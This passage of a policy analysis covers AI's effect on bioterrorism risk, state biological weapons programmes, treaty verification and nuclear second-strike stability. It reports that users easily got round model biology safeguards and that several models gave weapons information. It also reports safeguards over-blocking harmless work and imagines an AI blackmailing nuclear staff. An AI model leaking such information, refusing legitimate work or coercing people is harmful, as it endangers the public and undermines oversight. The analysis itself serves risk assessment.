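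Other assessments from late 2026 are mixed. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design task from beginning to end. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which beginners had five hours to write a plan with either the company's own model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers beginners material help. The trial cannot support such a firm conclusion because it had few participants, one with a very unusual score, and was meant to compare the two models with each other.

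Brent and McKelvey (2025) took a much more alarmed view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND. They argued that existing models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Models may be able to provide such guidance, but most people who had it in Hong and colleagues' trial still failed. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, makes the broader point that such evaluations fall far short of estimating real-world risk. Estimating that risk requires estimating how many people would try, how many would succeed and how many would die.

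### GovAI's estimate of deaths

Righetti attempts this for one kind of attack. One to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The estimate extends the willing-and-able model by multiplying six factors:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
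- the share of those who could also do it in the real world, where they have to obtain materials and avoid the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti compares the present with a future in which AI has passed two thresholds. The first is that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make a virus. The second is that AI helps them produce attack plans that a panel of security experts finds satisfactory.

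| Group | People with enough money | Share able to make a virus, now → with AI | Number who would try each year, per million, now → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| People with STEM bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

AI changes who is most likely to attack. If we multiply the figures in each row and ignore the difficulty of working outside a proper laboratory, PhDs account for just over half of the expected attempts by capable people today. With AI, their share falls to about a tenth, and people with STEM bachelor's degrees account for about 70 per cent. The PhDs' share falls only because a very large group of less-trained people become capable too.

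Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at about 20 per cent. The chance of such an epidemic in any year then rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, or from roughly once in 700 years to once in a century. An epidemic might kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The expected toll rises from 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000. These tolls are lower than the product of the central figures because Righetti's simulation draws each factor from a range. In almost every year nobody would die, but a rare epidemic would kill enough people to make the average high. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, the expected toll would reach 50,000 deaths a year.

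Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate. Their median was also 2,000 deaths a year without the AI advance, but 8,000 with it. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the typical reviewer was very unsure. For the AI scenario, the reviewers' median low estimate was 550 deaths a year and their median high estimate was 250,000, about 450 times as many. This range does not measure how far the reviewers disagreed with each other.

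Parry and colleagues' survey shows how wide such disagreements can be. They asked forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. After the forecasters learned the result of the laboratory trial and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates moved much closer together, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

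Hong and colleagues' trial can be compared with Righetti's first threshold, although it was shorter and its tasks were simpler than the threshold requires. It found no increase in success, but its margin of error is so wide that it cannot quite rule out the threshold's increase of 10 percentage points. The forecasters expected only 7 per cent of beginners with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They had overestimated how much AI would help in this trial, but many forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI improves on written tests.

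Impatience may also limit the risk. Righetti estimates that of every 100 would-be attackers who put in a month of work, only 32 would continue for three months and 8 for a year, partly because guns and bombs are easier. AI that helps only the most patient would therefore add few attackers. It would raise the risk substantially only if it made the work quick enough for people who now give up.

### Biohackers, insiders and governments

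In *Who Should We Fear More*, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) compare amateur "biohackers", disgruntled scientists and governments. Their model assumes that an attacker has to complete a series of steps, that powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each one, and that weak actors far outnumber powerful ones. They conclude that a powerful actor would probably be responsible if a biological attack occurred, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

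To see why, suppose a government has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step and 100 amateurs each have a 50 per cent chance. With ten steps, the government has a 35 per cent chance of completing them all, and the chance that at least one amateur does is about 9 per cent. With only three steps, the government's chance rises to 73 per cent, but we should expect 12 or 13 amateurs to succeed.

The example assumes that everyone tries, but governments have reasons not to. It also treats every step as equally hard. If AI removes the easy steps and leaves one that almost no amateur can complete, amateurs will remain a small part of the danger. So it matters a great deal whether hands-on skill is a lasting barrier or something amateurs can learn in a few weeks.

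Insiders are dangerous even without AI, because they already have skill, materials and a legitimate reason to be in a laboratory. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American government biodefense scientist, was solely responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Restricting chatbots would not have prevented an attack by someone with his expertise.

Money and trained staff do not guarantee success either. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult, had tens of thousands of followers, recruited scientists, and spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. It tried several times to make biological weapons, failed, and turned to chemical weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people.

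A group like Aum today could ask a chatbot why its experiments were failing without revealing itself to an outside expert, and it would have better laboratory technology. But Aum already had scientists who could read the published research, so a lack of basic knowledge was probably not its main problem. The case is therefore a reason to doubt that advice alone would have been enough, though we cannot predict from one failure in the 1990s how a similar group would do now.

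### Restraint and alarm

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 paper by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the American think tank CSIS, describes terrorist groups as conservative organisations for which a failed experiment can be fatal. Failure wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to its members. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade because they are cheap and they work. Most groups have shown little interest in killing large numbers of people with disease.

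Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to help terrorists mostly with propaganda, recruitment, fraud and ordinary planning. They acknowledge the biological danger and note that protein design tools have few safeguards. But they think the need for equipment, materials, organisation and practical know-how will remain a serious constraint. They consider AI more likely to make low-level attackers modestly more competent than to give them weapons of mass destruction.

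Bergen, writing in West Point's journal *CTC Sentinel*, is more alarmed but begins with the same history. The Islamic State once ruled more people than live in New York City and still produced only crude chemical weapons. A gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins had killed. Bergen also recalls that exaggerated fears of terrorists with such weapons helped lead the United States to invade Iraq.

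Bergen nevertheless thinks that AI and synthetic biology may remove the barriers that made those fears unrealistic. Terrorists are often well educated. In a study of 79 people behind five major attacks, Bergen and Swati Pandey found that every mastermind had a university degree. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told a researcher that they used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. When Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction, 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance".

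Bergen trusts the current warnings more than those before the Iraq war because they come from the leaders of AI companies instead of politicians. This argument is weak, since a company may also benefit when people believe its products are extraordinarily powerful. The evidence about what people can learn from the models is stronger and does not depend on anyone's motives.

CSIS's argument is more convincing for organised groups, which have to think about their members, their supporters and the next attack, than for one trained person who wants to kill as many people as possible and has no organisation to protect. Such people are very rare, so past terrorism provides little evidence about them. If AI makes them more capable, they may become dangerous long before most terrorist groups take an interest in biology.

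### What governments can do

Governments have to rely mainly on denial against hidden individuals. Righetti's six factors multiply, so halving any one would halve the expected deaths.

Screening DNA orders is one way to reduce the number of capable attackers. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism. Many already do, and governments can require the rest to follow. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises instead of ordering it. A report by IFP, an American think tank, recommends technical and legal safeguards for these machines, including cryptographic methods that would allow central screening without weakening security. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, argues that if most of the risk comes from people with few resources, governments should prioritize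 DNA screening, safeguards on AI, and intelligence work to find and stop attackers.

Restricting AI models is harder because the same answers help doctors and researchers. Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to a version with fewer biology safeguards than its public model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company cut the number of biology questions its public model blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 because the safeguards were stopping too much harmless work. It continued to block sensitive subjects such as virology.

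Safeguards also let some sensitive information through. Almost 90 per cent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting it despite them. A government can do little about a model that people have already downloaded, and CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on a single website in May 2026. Most are probably of no use to a bioterrorist, but restrictions on the best commercial models will protect the public only until a freely available model is good enough to help one.

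Preparing for outbreaks helps even after the other measures have failed. Early detection can stop a release from becoming an epidemic, while vaccines, medicines and protective equipment reduce the number of deaths. These preparations are expensive to maintain in years without an outbreak, but they also protect people from natural diseases and laboratory accidents. They could reduce the harm from a government's weapon too, whereas DNA screening and restrictions on chatbots do little to stop a state that can make its own DNA and train its own models.

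## Biology: whether AI gives governments reasons to build weapons

Most governments that could build biological weapons have chosen not to. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that more than 100 states had the capability, but in 2002 only 13 were suspected of developing such weapons, according to figures collected in *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2003). Most of the others held back because they saw little to gain, rather than because they lacked the skill, so AI will make them more likely to build weapons only if it changes their reasons, and there is almost no evidence that it has. AI might still help the few governments that do want such weapons to make better ones.

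### Why most governments have held back

A biological weapon is hard to control. Weather affects where it goes, it may infect the attacker's own troops, and a contagious disease may eventually reach the attacker's cities. Victims also usually fall ill days after exposure, so a commander cannot count on a result at a particular time, and the defender has time to treat people.

Biological weapons are also illegal and widely despised. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits their use in war. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or keep them. It had 190 members by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. A government that breaks the ban could lose allies it needs more than the weapon.

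Strong states also have alternatives to biological weapons. When the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, it told the public that they had unpredictable effects and little military use. Koblentz points out that it also gave them up because it already had formidable nuclear and conventional forces, and because officials worried that cheap, highly destructive weapons would spread to weaker countries. A government without such forces might decide differently.

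The political scientist Susan Martin has argued that biological weapons could deter attack much as nuclear weapons do, and so protect even small states. Koblentz disagrees, because a deterrent has to be both reliable and known to the enemy. A government can't deter an enemy with biological weapons it keeps secret, but describing them helps the enemy prepare vaccines and treatments. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept missiles with chemical and biological warheads in reserve to launch if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad, but the United States and Israel did not learn of the plan until 1995.

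Weapons that depend on surprise are more useful to attackers than to defenders, so Koblentz expects them to appeal mainly to states that are deeply dissatisfied with their position and willing to use force to change it.

### Control and protection

A government would find a biological weapon more useful if it could predict whom the weapon would harm. Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year surveying and interviewing weapons specialists for *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The specialists expected AI to help most with early research and design. It might also help with planning an attack, but the attack's result would remain very uncertain.

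One obstacle is a shortage of training data, because the later stages of weapons work have few civilian uses that would produce it. Koblentz notes that nobody could test a biological weapon realistically without experimenting on people on a massive scale. A government that still had the records of an old weapons programme would be better placed than one starting from scratch.

Stanford's AI-designed viruses infect only bacteria, so they don't show how an epidemic would spread among people, which depends on how people travel, whom they meet and what their governments do. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), written in the same month as the Stanford announcement, concludes that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but leaves the reasons against using them in place. The evidence supports this conclusion for one of those reasons, the difficulty of controlling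 how a disease spreads.

A government that can protect its own people has less reason to fear that an epidemic it starts will spread back to them. In 2003 Koblentz estimated that a new vaccine for biological defence would cost $300 million to $400 million and take eight to ten years to develop. Turning an organism into a weapon took two or three years. AI could shorten the search for a vaccine, but human trials would still take time.

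The government would then have to vaccinate its population, which is difficult and very hard to hide. Around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States began vaccinating people against one possible biological weapon. By late that year it had vaccinated more than 500,000 soldiers and military health workers, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it had planned to vaccinate. The idea that AI will let an attacker protect itself first is conjecture. Faster vaccine development would also help the victims of an attack, which could make attacking less worthwhile.

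### Blame and concealment

Deniable use is the most plausible attraction of biological weapons, because it does not require AI to solve the problem of control. The first signs of a deliberate outbreak can look like ordinary illness. Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s, and nobody noticed until its leaders' trial years later, partly because it had used harmless versions. South Africa's secret chemical and biological programme, which ran from 1981 to 1993, contributed to assassinations.

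Bajema and Zarka report that since the Cold War, governments have become less interested in battlefield weapons and more interested in covert, targeted or deniable operations. They suggest that authoritarian governments might use AI for repression at home or for hostile acts short of war. The fear is reasonable, but they give no example of a government doing this. As with cyber attacks, doubt about who is responsible encourages small operations more than very large ones.

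Koblentz also describes the danger of "catalytic war", in which a third party secretly starts a war between two others, for example by staging an attack that appears to come from one of them. During the Cold War, radar and satellites made this harder to do with nuclear weapons, because the superpowers could track missiles and aircraft. No such system exists for disease. AI could help investigators compare outbreaks and trace their origins, which would make deniable attacks less attractive. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat the ability to attribute an attack as a form of deterrence in its own right.

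AI might also make a weapons programme smaller and easier to hide. Small facilities were possible long before today's AI. In 1999 an American defence agency spent only $1.6 million building one that could have produced biological agents. The specialists Bajema and Zarka consulted thought that AI, particularly with robotics, might reduce the risk of detection further, though nobody has publicly shown that it has.

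If AI did reduce the number of scientists a biological weapons programme needs, foreign governments could lose their best source of information about such programmes. The most important discoveries about Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons came from insiders who defected. A programme that needed 50 scientists instead of 5,000 would have far fewer people who might talk.

### Better alternatives and wider gaps

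AI does not directly change the legal ban on biological weapons or the stigma against them, but it may change how they compare with other military options. It will probably make them even less attractive to the leading military powers, because a government with more accurate missiles, better drones and more capable hackers has less need of a weapon it cannot aim reliably.

A weaker rival might draw the opposite conclusion. Koblentz argued in 2003 that the overwhelming conventional superiority of Western states gave their enemies a strong incentive to look for other ways to fight. If AI increased that superiority, a government that expected to lose a conventional war might take more interest in biological weapons, even if AI gave its scientists no help with biology. The effect of AI is conjecture, but the incentive existed before AI. The incentive would be weakest for a state whose nuclear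 weapons already protected it from invasion.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union made biological weapons even though it had nuclear weapons, a huge army and a legal duty not to make them. It was also one of the three depositaries of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, along with Britain and the United States. Shortly after the United States gave up its programme, Soviet leaders decided to expand their own greatly and develop a new generation of weapons.

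Koblentz suggests that international agreements against biological weapons partly inspired the Soviet and Japanese programmes. A country that violates a treaty most others obey gains an unusual advantage, because its rivals have stopped building the same weapon and may have neglected their defences.

Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Its secrecy was stricter than the Soviet nuclear programme's. In 1970 American officials admitted they had no useful intelligence on Soviet production or stockpiles. They discovered how far they had underestimated the effort only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American intelligence agencies then doubled their estimate of the number of Soviet facilities.

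Soviet leaders struggled to stop the programme even when they wanted to. In May 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev issued a secret decree to halt Biopreparat's research, development and testing. General Yury Kalinin, who ran Biopreparat, inserted a loophole that let its funding continue and then withheld the decree from the institutes' directors. A foreign government that believed Gorbachev was sincere would still have been wrong to conclude that the work had stopped.

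This history weakens the argument that states with nuclear weapons have no use for biological ones. Koblentz notes that virtually all the nuclear states developed biological weapons at some point. But most later gave them up. The Soviet Union never used its new generation of biological weapons in war, so a state can have a reason to build such weapons without having a reason to use them.

### American accusations and the replies

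The US State Department reports each year on whether other countries keep their arms control promises. Its April 2025 edition, State Department (2025), assesses whether China, North Korea, Iran and Russia comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. It finds that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons programme, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The department believes North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s.

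Since 2021, the State Department has also accused Russia in its reports of maintaining an offensive programme. The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, rejected the first of these reports as a whole, complaining of false accusations and a "lack of any conclusive evidence", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. North Korea said in December 2017 that it opposed biological weapons and was not developing any.

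Only the accusation against China involves AI. American officials say that the Chinese military is using AI in biological and toxin research with potential military applications (The Washington Times, 2025). A great deal of medical research also has potential military applications. The claim is evidence that American officials worry about AI in a rival's laboratories, but it does not establish that AI has given China a reason to build a weapon.

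Outsiders cannot check most of these judgements, and American intelligence has both underestimated and overestimated biological weapons programmes. It missed Iraq's main production plant before the 1991 war. Before the 2003 invasion, it wrongly believed that Iraq had an active programme larger than its pre-1991 one. After the invasion, the CIA called two trailers the strongest evidence yet of biological warfare work, while other government experts thought they were for filling weather balloons. These errors justify caution about the findings on Russia and North Korea, but they do not make the denials more credible. The Soviet Union had also presented its weapons programme as civilian research.

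### When defence looks like preparation for attack

Scientists may need to study a biological weapon to develop a vaccine against it or a way to detect it. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work for protective and other peaceful purposes but does not define which activities qualify. A rival country that sees a secret laboratory handling dangerous organisms has to guess what it is for. If the rival builds its own secret laboratory in response, both countries may be less safe, even though neither wanted a weapon. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

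The United States has caused such suspicion itself. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small production facility, tested Soviet-designed bomblets and worked on an engineered organism. The agencies said the work was defensive and legal, but they had left some of it out of the yearly declarations the United States makes to the United Nations to build confidence.

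A state can also start a weapons programme because it fears an enemy's, even when the enemy has none. During the Second World War, Hitler had forbidden the development of biological weapons, but the Allies greatly overestimated German biological warfare research and so started crash programmes, some of them offensive.

AI is likely to make this dilemma worse by making intentions harder to read. A model that predicts how a virus might change could help a vaccine maker or a weapon maker, and their computer work would look much the same. In *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation, describes how Anthropic tried to judge users' intentions after it found misuse of its models that could support weapons development. It considered the organisms involved, users' institutions and countries, and whether they had hidden their identity. In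 one case Claude helped because the research was explicitly about making an organism weaker. Judging intent can be difficult even for a company that can read users' questions, and it will usually be harder for a foreign intelligence service.

Paxton also argues that competition over AI could extend to biology. Americans who call for keeping China away from the best models also say that those models may become immensely dangerous. Chinese leaders might then conclude that the United States is keeping a potential weapon for itself, and revise their view of its biological research. Paxton has no evidence that they have done so, but the argument fits with how governments have behaved before. Mitre's warning that keeping models from criminals could make rival states suspicious also applies.

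A government that fears an attack may decide to strike first. In August 1998 the United States launched missiles that destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which American officials linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. Some officials had doubted the intelligence and the legal grounds, but the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, asked what they would say if they spared the factory and nerve gas then killed people in New York. Sudan could not retaliate against the United States, which made the decision easier than a decision to strike China or Russia would be.

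### The talks on verification

The convention has no system for checking whether its members obey it. Governments spent years negotiating one, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said inspections would not be intrusive enough to catch a country that cheated but would still expose commercial and military secrets. Both complaints had some merit, because the equipment for making a biological weapon is common in ordinary industry. Lewis recalls that earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries.

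Supporters of inspections reply that even a small chance of exposure would deter most governments, because the weapons are of so little use to them. That is probably true, but the dissatisfied governments that worry Koblentz are the least likely to be deterred.

In 2022 the members set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda. By August 2026 they had agreed 93.5 per cent of its draft report, some of it only informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The nearly finished passages on verification only set out what future discussions might cover, so an inspection system is further away than that percentage suggests. The draft would also create two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation between members.

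Even this modest package could fail, because the group works by consensus and one country can block it. Agreement on individual paragraphs also lapses if members reject the whole report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without a deal.

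The working group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its work. In a message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded members that they still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). A full review conference follows in 2027.

President Trump proposed a different approach in September 2025, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the unexpected political support and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* notes that neither the White House nor the State Department released a plan, although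 American diplomats later invited other countries to join the initiative.

AI could help inspectors read declarations in many languages and compare them with scientific papers and trade records, but it cannot give them access to a laboratory that a government refuses to open. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly says that AI can help members interpret information but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* adds that someone could alter the monitoring algorithms to subvert the treaty.

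Violations are also rare, so even an accurate system would produce many false alarms. Suppose five of the 190 members were cheating, and the system flagged nine out of ten cheats but also one in 20 honest states. It would flag four or five cheats and about nine honest states, so roughly two out of three flags would be wrong. Inspectors could use such a list to decide where to look next. Without inspectors, it might only give rivals more reasons to suspect each other.

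### What a skilled state gains

A government with an established laboratory already knows the basics, and for known types of weapon its old methods may be good enough. Bajema and Zarka's specialists observed that many states prefer methods they have already tried, and doubted that governments would find AI easy to use. AI experts and biologists rarely work in the same teams, and secrecy makes it harder to bring them together.

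The same specialists nevertheless thought that skilled, well-funded states stood to gain the most from AI. Such states can train their own models on secret data and employ people who can recognise a wrong answer. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its models could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon, but this is less reassuring about states, which may already employ those experts. AI therefore probably gives a skilled state little help in making a known weapon, but could help it a good deal in making a more dangerous one. The specialists may have underestimated that help, because they gave their views in 2025 and AI has improved greatly since.

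Koblentz considered national programmes more numerous and more advanced than those of terrorists. That comparison is more than 20 years old, but no terrorist group since then is known to have come close to the Soviet programme. In Sandberg and Nelson's model of biohackers and governments, powerful actors likewise have the advantage when a weapon takes many difficult steps to make.

AI help in biology is therefore most likely to give non-state actors a new ability to attack, and they are probably the ones who would choose to release a contagious disease. But the claim that the danger comes mainly from them leaves out governments, which are better able to make the most destructive weapons. Governments have more to lose from using such weapons, but people can die even if no government decides to attack. In 1979, an accidental release from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at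 least 66 people.

A government that decides to give up a weapon does not always get rid of it. In 1975 congressional investigators found that the CIA had secretly kept a stock of toxins that the president had ordered destroyed years earlier. South Africa failed to account properly for the documents and materials from its programme, and they were still a security risk many years after it closed.

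## Weapons research: sudden military advantage and nuclear retaliation

AI is already doing original research in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Weapons research is only partly like that, because people also have to build the weapon, test it and train soldiers to use it. Rival states most fear losing their nuclear forces to an attack or having them blocked. That would be very hard to achieve with AI, but governments can act dangerously merely because they expect a rival to achieve it.

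### From an idea to a working weapon

AI can speed up every stage of weapons development, but it saves the most time before anyone builds anything.

| Stage | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and design | Searching past research and comparing many designs | Deciding what the armed forces need |
| Simulation | Writing the software and running more cases | Collecting real measurements to make the simulation accurate |
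| Prototype | Planning the work and controlling machine tools | Making parts, and remaking those that fail |
| Testing | Choosing tests and interpreting the results | Firing, flying or submerging the real thing |
| Production | Planning factories and spotting faults | Building the factories and obtaining materials |
| Use by trained forces | Writing manuals and running computer exercises | Practising, and changing tactics and organisation |

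The strongest evidence for fast progress comes from the first two stages. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that in December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. In October Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal model had solved a long-standing puzzle in under half an hour by working out where the unexplained numbers behind widely used American cryptographic standards came from. In both cases a computer could check the answer, so the model did not have to wait for an experiment.

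Medicine is slower. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and on 9 September 2026 gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval. According to the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. That timetable is a reason to doubt Fearon's suggestion, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that in some fields solving a computing problem can lead "almost immediately" to a new drug or vaccine.

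Drug trials exaggerate the delay that weapons would face, because a missile does not need a drug regulator's approval and a government at war might accept a missile that often fails. But the physical work would still limit how much time AI could save. Suppose a missile takes ten years to develop: three for design and simulation, two for prototypes and tests, and five for production and training. If AI made design and simulation ten times faster and changed nothing else, the missile would take 7.3 years, and even instant design and simulation would only reduce that to seven.

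Fearon adds that people have to agree on how to use an invention. A brilliant idea for a drone swarm leads to thousands of small decisions about factories, training and command, made by people with different interests. The country that best reorganises its arms industry may therefore gain the greatest military benefit, and that reorganisation is largely a political problem.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is less cautious and describes superintelligence as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". For that, AI would have to speed up the later stages of weapons development too, perhaps with robots that build the factories. This may happen, but satellites would probably detect the factories.

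Some military advantages do not require new factories. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy, who works on technology and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. An AI model that could analyse them all might improve American targeting without any visible change in American forces. Rivals may therefore find the fastest advances the hardest to detect.

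### What a decisive advantage would require

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz argues that people who favour an AI race often conflate two claims. The first is that it may be possible in principle to build AI that would give a superpower such a lead. The second, much stronger claim is that the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment. Mateusz doubts the second claim.

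One of Mateusz's reasons is that great military superiority has often failed to bring control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still did not get what it wanted. These cases show how hard it is to govern another country by force. They are weaker evidence about a state that only wants to disarm its rival, since that state would not have to occupy the rival's territory.

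Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

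Even enormous economic growth would therefore not allow a country with advanced AI to conquer a nuclear rival. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman likewise conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Horowitz (2026) also argues that AI's effect on strategic stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capability.

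Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to take away a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attacker could destroy all the weapons before the state launches them, cut the state's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear weapons carried on submarines are the hardest to find. The submarines can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them, but the sea is noisy and modern submarines are very quiet. Winter-Levy says that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other.

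To find submarines, AI would have to combine faint clues from many instruments. Sonar might pick up a sound, a magnetic sensor might detect the steel hull, and satellite radar might show a slight wake on the surface. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors. The attacker would then have to locate every submarine at the same moment, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

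Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. The attacker's true odds could be better or worse, because a broken code might expose all the submarines or a good decoy might protect several of them.

The defender can jam the sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in home waters that its own forces guard. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not follow. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

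States have held temporary military advantages before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force.

Mobile missiles are probably easier to find. China and Russia carry many of theirs on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges and often move at night or under cloud. An AI model could learn to recognise the trucks from photographs, including those of parades in Beijing, and search satellite images for them far faster than people can. An approximate location would be enough, because the attacker could bombard the surrounding area with nuclear weapons. If AI narrowed a launcher's possible location from 1,000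 square kilometres to 100, the attacker would need about a tenth as many warheads.

The Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong points out in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* (2019) that China and Russia rely mainly on mobile land-based missiles as a deterrent. Better surveillance therefore threatens them more than it threatens the United States. But many countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani's examples include stretching netting over roads and building decoy trucks, neither of which requires advanced AI. In a crisis, a country could also attack the surveillance satellites, though that would be a serious provocation.

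Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining so many sensors may be beyond any computer, because the attacker lacks information and faces an enemy trying to deceive it. Winter-Levy does not go that far. The recent mathematical results do not settle the question, because a mathematical problem contains the information needed to solve it, whereas a submarine's crew tries to reveal nothing. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private. No AI can predict the choice without information about the toss.

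### Disabling nuclear command

The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. An attacker would have to disable nearly all the important ones at once. Fearon notes that the disruption would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

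Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to help. An article in Lawfare describes a scenario in which a country with AGI sets "100 million Alan Turings" to work on its enemy's cyber defences. The threat has grown since Winter-Levy and Lalwani recorded their interview in November 2025, because AI agents have become much better at breaking into networks. But the companies and ministries they broke into were much less protected than a nuclear command network.

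Defenders can disconnect the most important systems from other networks, keep alternatives that use different software or no computer, and put code tables on paper. Fearon concedes that an AI able to brainwash or blackmail the people inside the system could get past these precautions, but a government facing such an AI would have worse problems than the safety of its missiles.

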